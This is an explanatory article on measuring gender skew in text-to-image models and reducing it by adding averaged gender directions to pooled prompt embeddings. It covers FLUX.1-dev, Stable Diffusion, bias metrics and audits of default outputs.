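# Steering the Gender of People in Generated Images by Adding and Averaging Prompt Embeddings

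## How does a prompt become a picture, and what is embedding arithmetic?

Text-to-image models are neural networks that produce a picture from a written description, the prompt. A separate network, the text encoder, first converts the prompt into one or more vectors (ordered lists of numbers). This prompt embedding, rather than the words themselves, guides image generation throughout. Vectors can be added, subtracted and averaged, so a researcher can subtract the embedding of "a photo of a nurse" from that of "a photo of a male nurse" and add the difference to the embedding of another prompt. Such edits are called embedding arithmetic. In *Embedding Arithmetic*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) use them to vary the gender and race of the people in generated images without retraining the model or rewriting the prompt.

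### Removing noise step by step

A diffusion model draws by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Training runs in the opposite direction. Developers take a real image, mix Gaussian noise into it, and train the network to work out what they mixed in. In the classic version the mixture at noise level t is

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where z₀ is the clean image, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows. The network receives z_t, the noise level and the prompt embedding c, and outputs an estimate of ε. Training minimises the squared error of that estimate. To make a new picture, the sampling program begins with pure noise, runs the network, takes away part of the estimated noise, and repeats.

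Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available models, does this on a compressed version of the image. An autoencoder shrinks the height and width by a factor of eight, so a 512-by-512 picture becomes a 64-by-64 grid. A decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels.

Newer models replace the curved path between image and noise with a straight one. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, set z_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε and train the network to predict the velocity ε − x₀, which is the rate of change along that line. FLUX.1, which the company Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, uses the same scheme, known as rectified flow. Each drawing step is then

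x_(t−Δt) = x_t − Δt · v(x_t, t, c)

Suppose one entry of the clean grid should be 2 and the starting noise there is −1. The true velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. A step of size 0.1 moves the entry from −1 to −0.7, and ten such steps bring it to 2.

With a perfect velocity, a single step of size 1 would be enough. In practice, many pictures fit the same prompt, so the estimate with the lowest expected error initially points towards their average. The estimate settles on one picture only as the grid fills in. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön use 26 steps with FLUX.1-dev, a version of FLUX.1 whose weights researchers can download.

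The model uses the same prompt embedding for every picture it generates from a given prompt, but starts each picture from different noise. One embedding therefore corresponds to a population of possible pictures, and "a photo of a nurse" can yield a man from one noise sample and a woman from the next. Editing the embedding changes that population.

### Guidance

A network trained as above often follows the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they randomly discard the condition (a class label in their experiments, a prompt in text-to-image models), so that one network learns to estimate noise both with and without it. At drawing time they combine the two estimates:

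ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

If the estimate for some entry is 1.0 without the prompt and 1.5 with it, then w = 3 gives 4 × 1.5 − 3 × 1.0 = 3.0. The formula exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the same rule, using an empty caption for the "no prompt" case and multiplying the difference by a scale s, equal to 1 + w. Guidance is also vector arithmetic, but it acts on the network's output at every step, whereas embedding arithmetic acts on the input.

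Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves individual images but makes them less varied. The same prompt embedding can therefore produce a narrower range of people at a higher guidance setting, so a count of men and women in a set of generated pictures describes the model only at the setting used.

FLUX.1-dev handles guidance differently. Greenberg (2025), who reconstructed the model from its source code in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, reports that the developers distilled it from their commercial version, training it to imitate guided outputs directly. The network now takes the guidance scale as an input, which Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön set to 3.5.

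### Token vectors and pooled embeddings

Text encoders first split a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their output can then take two forms: a sequence with one vector for each token, or a pooled embedding, which is a single vector for the whole prompt.

OpenAI trained CLIP, the encoder in the first Stable Diffusion models, on hundreds of millions of image–caption pairs so that matching images and captions receive similar vectors. CLIP's token sequence always has 77 places. *DebFilter* (Lee and Kim, 2026) shows that "A CEO in an office" becomes a start marker, the five words, and end markers that fill the remaining places. Google trained T5, another encoder, on text alone, and it is better suited to long and intricate prompts.

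Subtracting token vectors position by position can pair the wrong words. The fifth word is "nurse" in "a photo of a nurse" but "male" in "a photo of a male nurse", so the subtraction pairs "male" with "nurse" and "nurse" with an end marker. Pooled embeddings avoid this problem because they represent each whole prompt as a single vector.

Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x use only token vectors, and Lee and Kim point out that the prompt enters these models only through cross-attention. In a cross-attention layer, each position in the image grid produces a query vector, and each token produces a key vector and a value vector. The layer takes the dot product of the query with every key by multiplying matching entries and summing them. It rescales these scores into weights that add up to 1, then returns the weighted average of the values to the image position. A patch where a face is forming can therefore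 draw heavily on "CEO" while a patch of background draws on "office".

The prompt enters FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 by two routes. In one, token vectors join the image vectors in a single sequence, and attention runs over the whole sequence, so information flows in both directions between text and image. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the developer of FLUX.1, describes this joint attention in that model.

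The pooled CLIP embedding enters the network differently, through modulation. Greenberg reports that FLUX.1 projects the pooled vector to 3,072 numbers and adds it to two vectors of the same length, which encode the current time step and the guidance scale. From the sum, each block of the network computes factors that scale its internal features, offsets that shift them, and gates that set how much of the block's result to keep. These values are the same at every image position, so the pooled embedding cannot target one part of the picture.

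| Model | Token vectors | Their way in | Pooled embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x | CLIP, 77 places | Cross-attention | None |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | Joint attention | 2,048 numbers from two CLIP encoders, by modulation |
| FLUX.1-dev | T5 only, up to 512 places | Joint attention | 768 numbers from one CLIP encoder, by modulation |

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön edit only the pooled embedding, so when they steer a FLUX.1-dev prompt, the image network receives an altered pooled vector alongside T5 vectors that still encode the original wording. They reason that T5 governs fine linguistic structure while the pooled CLIP vector holds global attributes, including demographics. Their later paper, *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), also leaves T5 out of the arithmetic for Stable Diffusion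 3.5 Large.

The design of the models makes that division of labour plausible but doesn't prove it. Esser and colleagues hold that the pooled vector keeps only coarse information about the prompt, which is why they feed in token vectors as well. When they switched T5 off in Stable Diffusion 3, human raters preferred the version without T5 in 50% of comparisons on looks, 46% on faithfulness to the prompt and 38% on written text inside the image. T5 evidently matters less for ordinary content than for spelling. But the test kept the CLIP token vectors, which FLUX.1-dev lacks, so it can't show how much information the pooled vector carries by itself.

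*DiTailed* (2026) notes that Qwen-Image, a newer model, takes its embeddings from a vision-language model instead of using the pooled CLIP vector. A method written for that vector would need reworking for Qwen-Image.

### The arithmetic itself

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show every operation. Suppose the neutral prompt has the embedding n = (10, 5) and the gendered prompt has the embedding m = (13, 9).

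Subtracting entry by entry gives the difference d = m − n = (3, 4). The length of d is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing d by its length gives u = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 that points in the same direction.

Adding a direction to a vector moves the vector along that direction, and a multiplier, the steering strength α, sets how far. With α = 0.5, n + α·d = (11.5, 7), which is the average of n and m. With α = 1 the result is m, and with α = 2 it is beyond m, at (16, 13). How far a given α moves a vector depends on the length of the direction it multiplies, so α = 1 moves n by 5 units along d but by only 1 unit along u.

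Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). For n and d it is (30 + 20) / (11.18 × 5) ≈ 0.89. For n and m it is about 0.99, although m differs from n by the entire gender difference. Two embeddings can be nearly parallel even when their prompts produce visibly different people.

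Projection splits a vector into a part along a given direction and a remainder at right angles to that direction. The dot product of n with u is 6 + 4 = 10, so the part of n along u is 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) and the remainder is (4, −3). For m, the part along u is (9, 12) and the remainder is the same. Adding d therefore lengthened the part along u and left the remainder unchanged. Some methods instead delete the part along u.

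These identities hold exactly for the vectors but are not guaranteed to hold for the pictures, because the embedding passes through dozens of nonlinear layers before it affects a pixel. The midpoint of two embeddings may not produce an even mixture of two kinds of image, and the uniform or the hospital ward may change in the picture even when the remainder of the embedding stays fixed.

### Where the idea comes from

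The idea that directions in a vector space carry meaning became popular with word2vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it in large collections of text. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained it on 1.6 billion words in under a day in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. In the best-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) noted the limits of combining words in a follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, observing that "Canada" and "Air" cannot easily be combined to produce "Air Canada".

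Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used the analogy to measure gender. They collected ten word pairs, such as she–he, woman–man and daughter–son, and compared the words' 300-dimensional word2vec vectors, trained on Google News. The ten differences between paired vectors pointed in different directions because words have several senses ("to grandfather a regulation"), each pair has its own associations, and word counts are noisy. The researchers therefore found the one direction that accounted for most of the variation among the differences.

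They also projected occupation words onto the simpler she–he difference. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" end. The positions correlated moderately with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is (rank correlation 0.51). Across 327 occupations, the average cosine similarity with the extracted gender direction, ignoring sign, was 0.08. Random vectors in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05, so gender is a real but modest part of what these vectors encode.

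Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the words "male" and "female" both lay on the female side of the gender direction, with "female" further out. They speculated that this was because writers tend to state a gender when it is unexpected, as in "male nurse". Of the ten word pairs, female–male was also the worst at sorting stereotypically gendered words, with 75% correct compared with 89% for she–he. The difference between the embeddings of the prompts "male nurse" and "nurse" may therefore contain more than maleness.

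Researchers used vector arithmetic to control generated images before they used text prompts. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) worked with a generator that turned a vector of 100 random numbers, called Z, into a picture in a single pass. They picked out generated faces by eye and combined their Z vectors. In one example, which *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) also describes, they subtracted a man without glasses from a man with glasses, added a woman without glasses, and got a woman with glasses. Results were unstable when each concept came from a single face, but became consistent when Radford and colleagues averaged three Z vectors per concept. They also built a "turn" vector from faces looking left and right, and adding it to random samples rotated the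 head. *Optimizing the Latent Space of Generative Networks* (2017) repeats the glasses example on another kind of generator, again averaging three vectors per concept. For these demonstrations, both papers show a few pictures and give no success rate.

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön cite this work as arithmetic on "conditional embeddings", but the face generator in the original paper took no text or other condition as input, and Z was its random noise. Each Z vector produces one picture, so adding Z vectors edits a single picture, and a viewer can judge the result by looking at it. A prompt embedding is shared by every picture generated from that prompt, so judging an edit to it requires generating many images and counting who appears in them.

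## Are neutral prompts neutral, and how is that measured?

Prompts that state no gender usually still produce images skewed toward one gender. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön generated 100 portraits of nurses with FLUX.1-dev from such a prompt, and their classifier labelled all of them female. Such a skew is harder to explain than to measure, because either a skewed embedding or skewed training images could produce the same count.

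### Female share, deviation and entropy

The simplest measure is the female share, which is the number of images labelled female divided by the number labelled either female or male. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) use it in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, after discarding images with no person, with nobody of recognisable gender, or with both a man and a woman. If they discard 20 of 200 images and 45 of the remaining 180 are labelled female, the female share is 25%.

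Deviation from 50% is the gap between that figure and an even split, here 25 percentage points. Making 50% the goal is a separate choice from measuring the gap. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of fairness audits, defines bias as a measured disparity, without setting an ideal or a pass mark. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön aim for an even split in every occupation because they consider occupation-specific targets subjective. Girrbach and colleagues also compare their counts with US labour statistics, in which women make up more than 90% of dental hygienists. A model that drew 90% women for that job would roughly match the workforce but deviate from parity by 40 percentage points.

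Gender entropy, the diversity score that Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön use, is

H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

where p is the female share written as a fraction. For p = 0.25 the first term is 0.50 and the second is about 0.31, so H is about 0.81.

| Gender entropy | Approximate split |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0/100 |
| 0.08 | 1/99 |
| 0.50 | 11/89 |
| 0.81 | 25/75 |
| 0.95 | 37/63 |
| 0.99 | 44/56 |
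| 1.00 | 50/50 |

Entropy rises quickly when the split is very uneven and slowly near parity. Going from 1/99 to 11/89 raises it by 0.42, while going from 37/63 to an even split raises it by only 0.05. A 37/63 split therefore scores 0.95, which sounds closer to parity than it is. Entropy also gives 11% women and 89% women the same score, so a method that overshot and reversed a stereotype could appear to have changed nothing.

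With FLUX.1-dev, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön measured default entropies of 0.08 for mechanics, 0.41 for flight attendants (about 8/92) and 0.50 for firefighters. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, none of the four occupations they tested exceeded 0.10. Each figure comes from 100 images, so chance could have affected it. One woman in 100 images is compatible with a true share of women of up to about 5%, which corresponds to an entropy of nearly 0.3.

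Neither measure records what the people are doing. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) shows examples from several generators in which the requested gender appears each time, but the men do the job while the women pose for the camera.

### Does the picture still show the occupation?

A method could balance the genders by generating people who no longer look like nurses. To detect this, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön compute a Concept Coherence Score. They ask three visual question-answering models, which answer written questions about pictures, whether the person in each image is a nurse, yes or no. The score is the probability assigned to "yes", averaged over the three models and then over all the images.

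The score was tested on 30 real photographs of carpenters, 30 FLUX images of carpenters and 30 unrelated pictures. Both sets of carpenters had median scores above 0.45, and the unrelated pictures scored below 0.25. A score of 0.6 is therefore good and does not mean that 60% of the images are right. The test covered only one occupation and did not compare male carpenters with female ones. If the question-answering models associate carpentry with men, steering the image from a man to a woman could lower the score even if the tools and workshop stay the same.

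The common alternative, CLIPScore, is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the prompt. Measuring neutrality with it is circular when CLIP also encodes the prompt that guides generation. If CLIP places "doctor" nearer to men, that association can make the generator produce more images of male doctors and also raise those images' scores.

Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) measured this effect in *Bias Begets Bias*. On the same set of images, male medical professionals scored 0.02 higher than female ones for the prompt "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". They estimate that a model that generated only male doctors and only female nurses would score over 5% higher than a balanced model. They propose comparing each image with both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keeping the higher score. This score stayed roughly constant as they varied the gender ratio. Thirugnana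 Sambandham and Schön avoid the circularity by choosing question-answering models that do not use FLUX.1-dev's CLIP encoder, although those models may also have gender associations.

### The limits of gender classifiers

Most of these counts depend on automatic classifiers, which usually have only two labels. Girrbach and colleagues tried adding "nonbinary" as an option for their classifier, a vision-language model. The model assigned that label to 332 of about 5.7 million detected people, too few to analyse.

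The labels also rest entirely on appearance, because a generated person has no gender beyond what the picture suggests. Kuchlous and colleagues warn that sorting generated people by physical features can reinforce stereotypes about how men and women look. The setting can influence a label too, so Girrbach and colleagues crop the image to each person before classification.

Reported accuracy for gender classifiers is high, but the tests are often easy. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön use a classifier trained on FairFace, a collection of face photographs. They tested it on FLUX portraits whose prompts stated the person's gender and race. The classifier matched the stated gender every time, and DeepFace, another face-analysis tool, did so in 95.7% of cases. Such prompts specify a recognisable man or woman, so they do not produce the masked firefighters or ambiguous faces that a neutral prompt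 can.

Small classifier errors affect measured gender entropy most when the population is heavily skewed toward one gender. If a classifier mislabels 4% of an all-male set, the measured entropy is about 0.24 instead of 0.

Other checks are closer to ordinary use. Girrbach and colleagues' classifier agreed with human annotators on 228 of 229 photographs of real people. In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) labelled 1,800 images from their own experiments by hand and found that CLIP classified 96% of them correctly.

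### What current models draw by default

The defaults of current models are far too skewed to be explained by errors of a few per cent. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) audited OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with four short prompts, each followed by the word "photorealistic". He generated 400 images per prompt from each model, 3,200 in all, and labelled them with DeepFace.

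| Prompt | Female share, GPT Image 1.5 | Female share, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |
| All four | 29.4% | 93.7% |

The two models have opposite defaults, and wording strongly affects one of them. GPT Image 1.5 drew almost no women for "a human being" but mostly women for "someone". Across both models, the female share was 61.5% (an entropy of 0.96), which looks nearly balanced even though neither model was close to balanced on most of the prompts.

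Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for male-dominated training data and that OpenAI's model may follow its data more closely. He treated both systems as black boxes, so the audit cannot test either explanation or separate the influence of the text encoder from that of later training.

Girrbach and colleagues tested five open models, two versions of FLUX.1 and three of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. They wrote 3,217 neutral prompts and analysed about 2.29 million images after filtering. The models generally produced images of men by default, and occupations were the most polarised category. The average female share was about 96% for nursing jobs and 1% for construction jobs. For prompts that paired a person with an everyday object, such as a pillow or a guitar, female shares clustered around 40%.

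Replacing "a person" with "someone", "an individual", "a friend" or "a colleague" had only slight effects in these models. This does not contradict Balestri's result, because Girrbach and colleagues' prompts also named an activity, place, object or job, whereas Balestri's contained little besides the word for a human being.

Newer models still have stereotyped defaults. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) tested GPT Image 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3 on 1,831 neutral prompts, with a vision-language model as the judge. All four averaged above 3 on a bias scale from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 had the highest bias score, 3.49, even though 99.6% of its images matched their prompts. The benchmark also covers race and religion, so its scores can't be converted into the percentage of women in the images.

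### Are neutral embeddings closer to masculine ones?

One possible source of the skew is the prompt embedding. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia examined this in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1 in *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023). They took image captions containing "person" or "people" and made a feminine and a masculine version of each by replacing that word with "woman" or "man", or the plural. They then generated an image from each of the three captions, using the same starting noise, and compared the three at each stage of generation.

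Neutral prompts were closer to their masculine versions than to their feminine ones at every stage compared. For one set of 418 captions, the average cosine similarity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 0.931 between neutral and masculine text embeddings and 0.909 between neutral and feminine ones. In both versions 2.0 and 2.1, the figures were 0.982 for masculine and 0.980 for feminine. The compressed image grids at the end of denoising and the finished pictures from neutral prompts were also closer to the masculine ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that gender bias originates in the text embedding and persists through generation.

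The evidence doesn't show that differences in the text encoder cause the later ones, even though the encoder comes first in the pipeline. The encoder and the image network both learn from captioned pictures, and similar imbalances in those pictures could skew each of them separately.

The sizes of the gaps also fit poorly with a simple causal story. Between versions 1.4 and 2.0 the gap between the masculine and feminine cosines shrank from 0.022 to 0.002 in the embeddings, but only from 0.028 to 0.023 in the final image grids. The versions use different encoders, so their cosines are not strictly comparable, but the embedding gap alone clearly does not predict the image gap. Wu and colleagues also measured the similarity of whole pictures, including clothing and background, and did not count men and women. (Cosines to gendered midpoints and the gender-leaning score of FairT2V, a method for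 generated video, belong with the averaging of male and female embeddings.)

### A theorem about closeness

Kuchlous and colleagues prove that a neutral embedding close enough to a gendered one must produce a skewed population of images. They compare populations by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two populations assign to the same set of images. It is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with no image in common. They call a model balanced if the population for "nurse" is within 1 − v of the population for each gendered prompt, where v is the minimum share required for that gender (0.5 for an even split).

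The theorem has three conditions:

- **Smoothness.** Moving the prompt embedding by a distance d changes the network's denoising output by at most L · d, for some constant L, whatever the noisy image and the noise level.
- **Distinct groups.** The populations for "male nurse" and "female nurse" are at least 1 − ε apart, where ε is less than half the smallest required share.
- **Closeness.** The embedding of "nurse" is within ε / (L√T) of one gendered embedding, say that of "female nurse", where T is the length of the denoising process.

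The proof then takes four steps.

1. By smoothness, the denoising outputs for "nurse" and "female nurse" never differ by more than L · d.
2. A standard result about diffusion processes adds up the squared differences over time. It bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two populations are, by T · L² · d².
3. Pinsker's inequality, which relates the two measures, bounds the total variation distance by L · d · √T. The closeness condition makes this at most ε.
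4. The male and female populations are at least 1 − ε apart, and the neutral population is within ε of the female one. The neutral population must therefore be at least 1 − 2ε from the male one, which is more than balance allows.

With ε = 0.1, the "nurse" population is within 0.1 of the "female nurse" population and at least 0.8 from the "male nurse" population. If the "nurse" population were an even split of the two, its distance from the "male nurse" population would be at most 0.5.

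Kuchlous and colleagues call the closeness condition an "extremely strong requirement". The theorem does not specify L, but if L√T is 10 and ε is 0.1, the two embeddings can be at most 0.01 apart. For vectors of length 1, that means a cosine similarity of at least 0.99995. The averages in Wu and colleagues' data are at most 0.982.

For an even split, the conditions also require the neutral embedding to be more than twice as far from one gendered embedding as from the other. This is because ε is then below 0.25 and, by the smoothness bound, two populations that are 1 − 2ε apart must have embeddings at least (1 − 2ε) / (L√T) apart. For vectors of length 1, Wu and colleagues' average cosines correspond to distances of about 0.37 and 0.43 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 0.19 and 0.20 in the later versions, so neither pair differs by anything close to a factor of two.

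Kuchlous and colleagues describe an unbiased embedding as a necessary condition for a balanced model. Their theorem proves this only when the embedding is extremely close to one gender. It does not show that an embedding slightly nearer to "male nurse" than to "female nurse" causes a skew.

### Training on balanced images

Across 146 professions in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same researchers found a mild correlation between the gender lean of a profession's CLIP embedding and the proportion of men in the images generated for it. However, the training images were also unbalanced, so the researchers could not tell from the correlation whether the embeddings or the training images were responsible.

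The researchers trained a small diffusion model from scratch on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and generic people, with 6,000 men and 6,000 women in each category. They tried to keep everything except gender the same within a category. For example, male and female nurses all wore blue scrubs and stood in a modern hospital. For the prompts, they used word2vec vectors with a known gender lean. "Nurse" was closer to "woman" (cosine similarity 0.441) than to "man" (0.255), "philosopher" was closer to "man" (0.290) than to "woman" (0.176), and "person" was almost equally close to both.

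During training, each picture of a male nurse appeared under the words "man", "nurse" and "person", and each picture of a female nurse under "woman", "nurse" and "person". The word "nurse" therefore accompanied equal numbers of men and women. If the model still drew more women for "nurse", it may have carried over what it learned about the nearby vector for "woman".

Kuchlous and colleagues generated 170 images per prompt, each only 64 by 64 pixels. They discarded images with poor quality, unclear gender or the wrong occupation, and two reviewers agreed on labels for the rest.

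| Prompt | Usable images | Female share | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | 109 | 59.6% | 50–69% |
| "philosopher" | 130 | 44.6% | 36–53% |
| "person" | 139 | 50.4% | 42–59% |

The shares lean in the same directions as the embeddings, but the individual results are uncertain. The interval for philosophers includes an even split, and the interval for nurses barely excludes one. The 15-point difference between the two occupations is stronger evidence, since chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

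This is better causal evidence than a correlation across finished models, because unequal numbers of men and women in the training pictures cannot explain the result. But it comes from one training run, and Kuchlous and colleagues did not retrain the model with the gender lean of the embeddings reversed to see whether the output reversed too. They also discarded more than a third of the nurse images, which could have skewed the count if male nurses were harder to recognise at that size.

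The effect was also small. A female share of 59.6% corresponds to an entropy of 0.97, while FLUX.1-dev's default entropy for nurses is 0.00. The models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the experiment is not evidence that biased embeddings alone produce skews as extreme as those in large models.

### Distances inside the model

Zeng and colleagues measured closeness later in the pipeline. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, a larger successor, remove noise with a U-Net, a network that narrows to a compact middle layer and then widens again. The researchers recorded that layer's activity for neutral, male and female versions of prompts about ten professions. They then subtracted the neutral–male cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from the neutral–female distance. A positive result means the neutral version is closer to the male one.

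In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the difference was −0.0003 for teachers, whose images were 58% female, and 0.0470 for pilots, whose images were 2% female. Calculated from the published figures for all ten professions, the rank correlation between the difference and the female share is about −0.83 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about −0.78 in SDXL. There are exceptions to the pattern. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the difference leaned slightly more male for doctors than for chefs, but 45% of the doctors were women, compared with 12% of the chefs.

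Four of the 100 supposedly neutral prompts contain "his" or "her", as in "A lawyer reviewing documents at his desk before a trial". These words would tend to shift the internal distance and the female share in the same direction, which could slightly inflate the correlation between them.

The larger problem is that the distance may predict the female share because both reflect the same emerging image. By the middle layer, the network has begun to turn the prompt into a picture. If it is about to draw a male pilot, its internal state should resemble the state for "a male pilot", wherever that tendency comes from. Testing whether the prompt embedding influences the outcome requires changing that embedding while keeping the trained network fixed, then counting the men and women again.

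## How is a gender direction estimated?

A gender direction is a vector meant to shift gender in a prompt embedding while changing as little else as possible. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön estimate one direction for "male" and another for "female" by comparing prompts. The calculation uses only the text encoder, so it needs no images or training.

### From matched prompts to an average

For FLUX.1-dev, the procedure has four steps.

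1. Choose a set of occupations. The researchers drew ten at random from 146 professions in US labour statistics: interior designer, doctor, engineer, teacher, childcare worker, clergy, police officer, CEO, artist and mechanic.
2. Write two prompts for each occupation that differ only in the gender word, such as "a photo portrait of a doctor" and "a photo portrait of a male doctor".
3. Compute the pooled CLIP embedding of each prompt and subtract the neutral one from the gendered one.
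4. Average the ten differences.

As a formula,

v = (1/K) · Σₖ [E(gendered prompt k) − E(neutral prompt k)]

where E gives the pooled embedding and K is the number of occupations. The researchers settled on K = 10 after trying smaller sets.

Suppose the difference is (4, 1) for doctors and (2, −1) for mechanics. The average is (3, 0), which keeps what the two differences have in common. The second entries, 1 and −1, cancel.

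Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön repeat the calculation for "female", for four racial categories (white, black, Asian and Indian) and for the eight combinations of gender and race. This brings the total to 14 vectors, which they store in a table. To generate an image, they draw a vector from the table according to the mix of people they want, multiply it by the steering strength α, and add it to the pooled embedding of the user's prompt.

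There is a mathematical reason to use the average. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that it is the single shift that brings the starting embeddings closest to their counterparts, measured by mean squared distance. If dₖ is the difference for occupation k and d̄ is the average difference, then for any candidate vector v

mean of |dₖ − v|² = mean of |dₖ − d̄|² + |d̄ − v|²

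Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v equals the average. Im and Li state the theorem for the internal activations of language models, but the algebra holds for any vectors. Here the theorem is about distances between embeddings, so it doesn't guarantee that the average produces the best pictures.

The average can also fit some occupations poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the fit by taking the cosine similarity between each difference and the average. In the example above, the cosine similarity is 0.97 for doctors and 0.89 for mechanics, so the average fits doctors slightly better.

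### Why the wording has to match

The average of the differences equals the average gendered embedding minus the average neutral embedding, so the result doesn't depend on which neutral prompt is paired with which gendered one, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes. But both sets need to contain the same occupations and phrasing. If the gendered prompts described male mechanics and the neutral ones described nurses, the direction would also include the difference between a mechanic and a nurse.

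In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) estimated a direction for age by contrasting "young woman" with "old man", but adding it changed gender as well as age. They got a cleaner edit by contrasting "young person" with "old person" and using only the vectors of the tokens that express age.

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) proves that, even when two prompts have matched wording, subtracting their embeddings cancels the shared words completely only if every embedding is a sum of separate vectors, one for each part of the prompt. The embedding of "male doctor" would have to be exactly a "male" vector plus a "doctor" vector plus a constant.

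Real encoders only approximate this, because neighbouring words affect one another's meaning. In "a photo of a green house", for example, "house" affects the meaning of "green". Trager and colleagues averaged over several colours and objects to obtain a vector for "green" that represented the colour, and used it to generate green-coloured houses with Stable Diffusion 2.1. "Male nurse" may similarly have associations that "male engineer" lacks, and averaging over occupations should weaken them.

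Averaging does not remove associations that most of the prompts share. *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (2024) uses the same noun in both prompts of each pair and averages over many pairs, but a direction for a vehicle's price could still change which way the car faced. *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) obtained a direction from only one pair of prompts, and it changed other attributes as well as gender, so the images differed markedly from the originals.

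### What α measures

The meaning of a given α depends on whether the researchers scaled the direction first. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön write that they scale the averaged vector to unit length "for our analysis". That phrase may refer only to their cosine comparisons or also to steering.

Scaling the direction to unit length makes a large difference. The main comparison uses α = 1.25. At that value, adding the unscaled male direction would move the ten occupations' average neutral embedding past their average male embedding by a quarter of the distance between the two. If the averages were 8 units apart, a unit vector with the same α would cover only about 16% of that distance.

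Scaling also removes any difference in length between the two gender directions. If the female direction were 10 units long and the male one 8, the same α would move a prompt further with the female direction unless both were first scaled to the same length.

Ekin and Gandelsman scale their directions to unit length and search for a usable range of strengths for each concept. Their program generates images at several strengths and keeps the strengths whose images differ visibly from the original without departing too far from it.

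### Which baseline to subtract

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön estimate a direction for each gender relative to the neutral prompts. The main alternative is to subtract male embeddings from female ones, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with word pairs such as mother–father.

Let N, F and M be the average embeddings of the neutral, female and male prompts. The two directions measured from neutral can then be written as

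F − N = s + g and M − N = s − g

Here s is the average of the male and female directions, and it represents what both gender words add. The difference between the words is represented by g, which is half the result of subtracting the male direction from the female one. s runs from the neutral average to the midpoint between the male and female averages, and g runs from that midpoint to the female average.

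| Definition | In terms of s and g | Result of adding it to N |
|---|---|---|
| Female minus neutral | s + g | F |
| Male minus neutral | s − g | M |
| Female minus male | 2g | N + 2g, which is F + g − s |

Subtracting male from female removes s, which helps if s is unrelated to gender. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) makes a similar argument about distances inside a diffusion model. If the prompts for a man and a woman both happen to produce black-and-white pictures, a prompt that produces a colour picture will be far from both. Subtracting one distance from the other largely cancels the effect of colour.

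The drawback is that the steered embedding may no longer resemble that of any real prompt. Adding g to the neutral average gives N + g, which still differs from the female average by s. If the image network uses s to detect that the prompt specifies a gender, leaving s out could weaken the edit.

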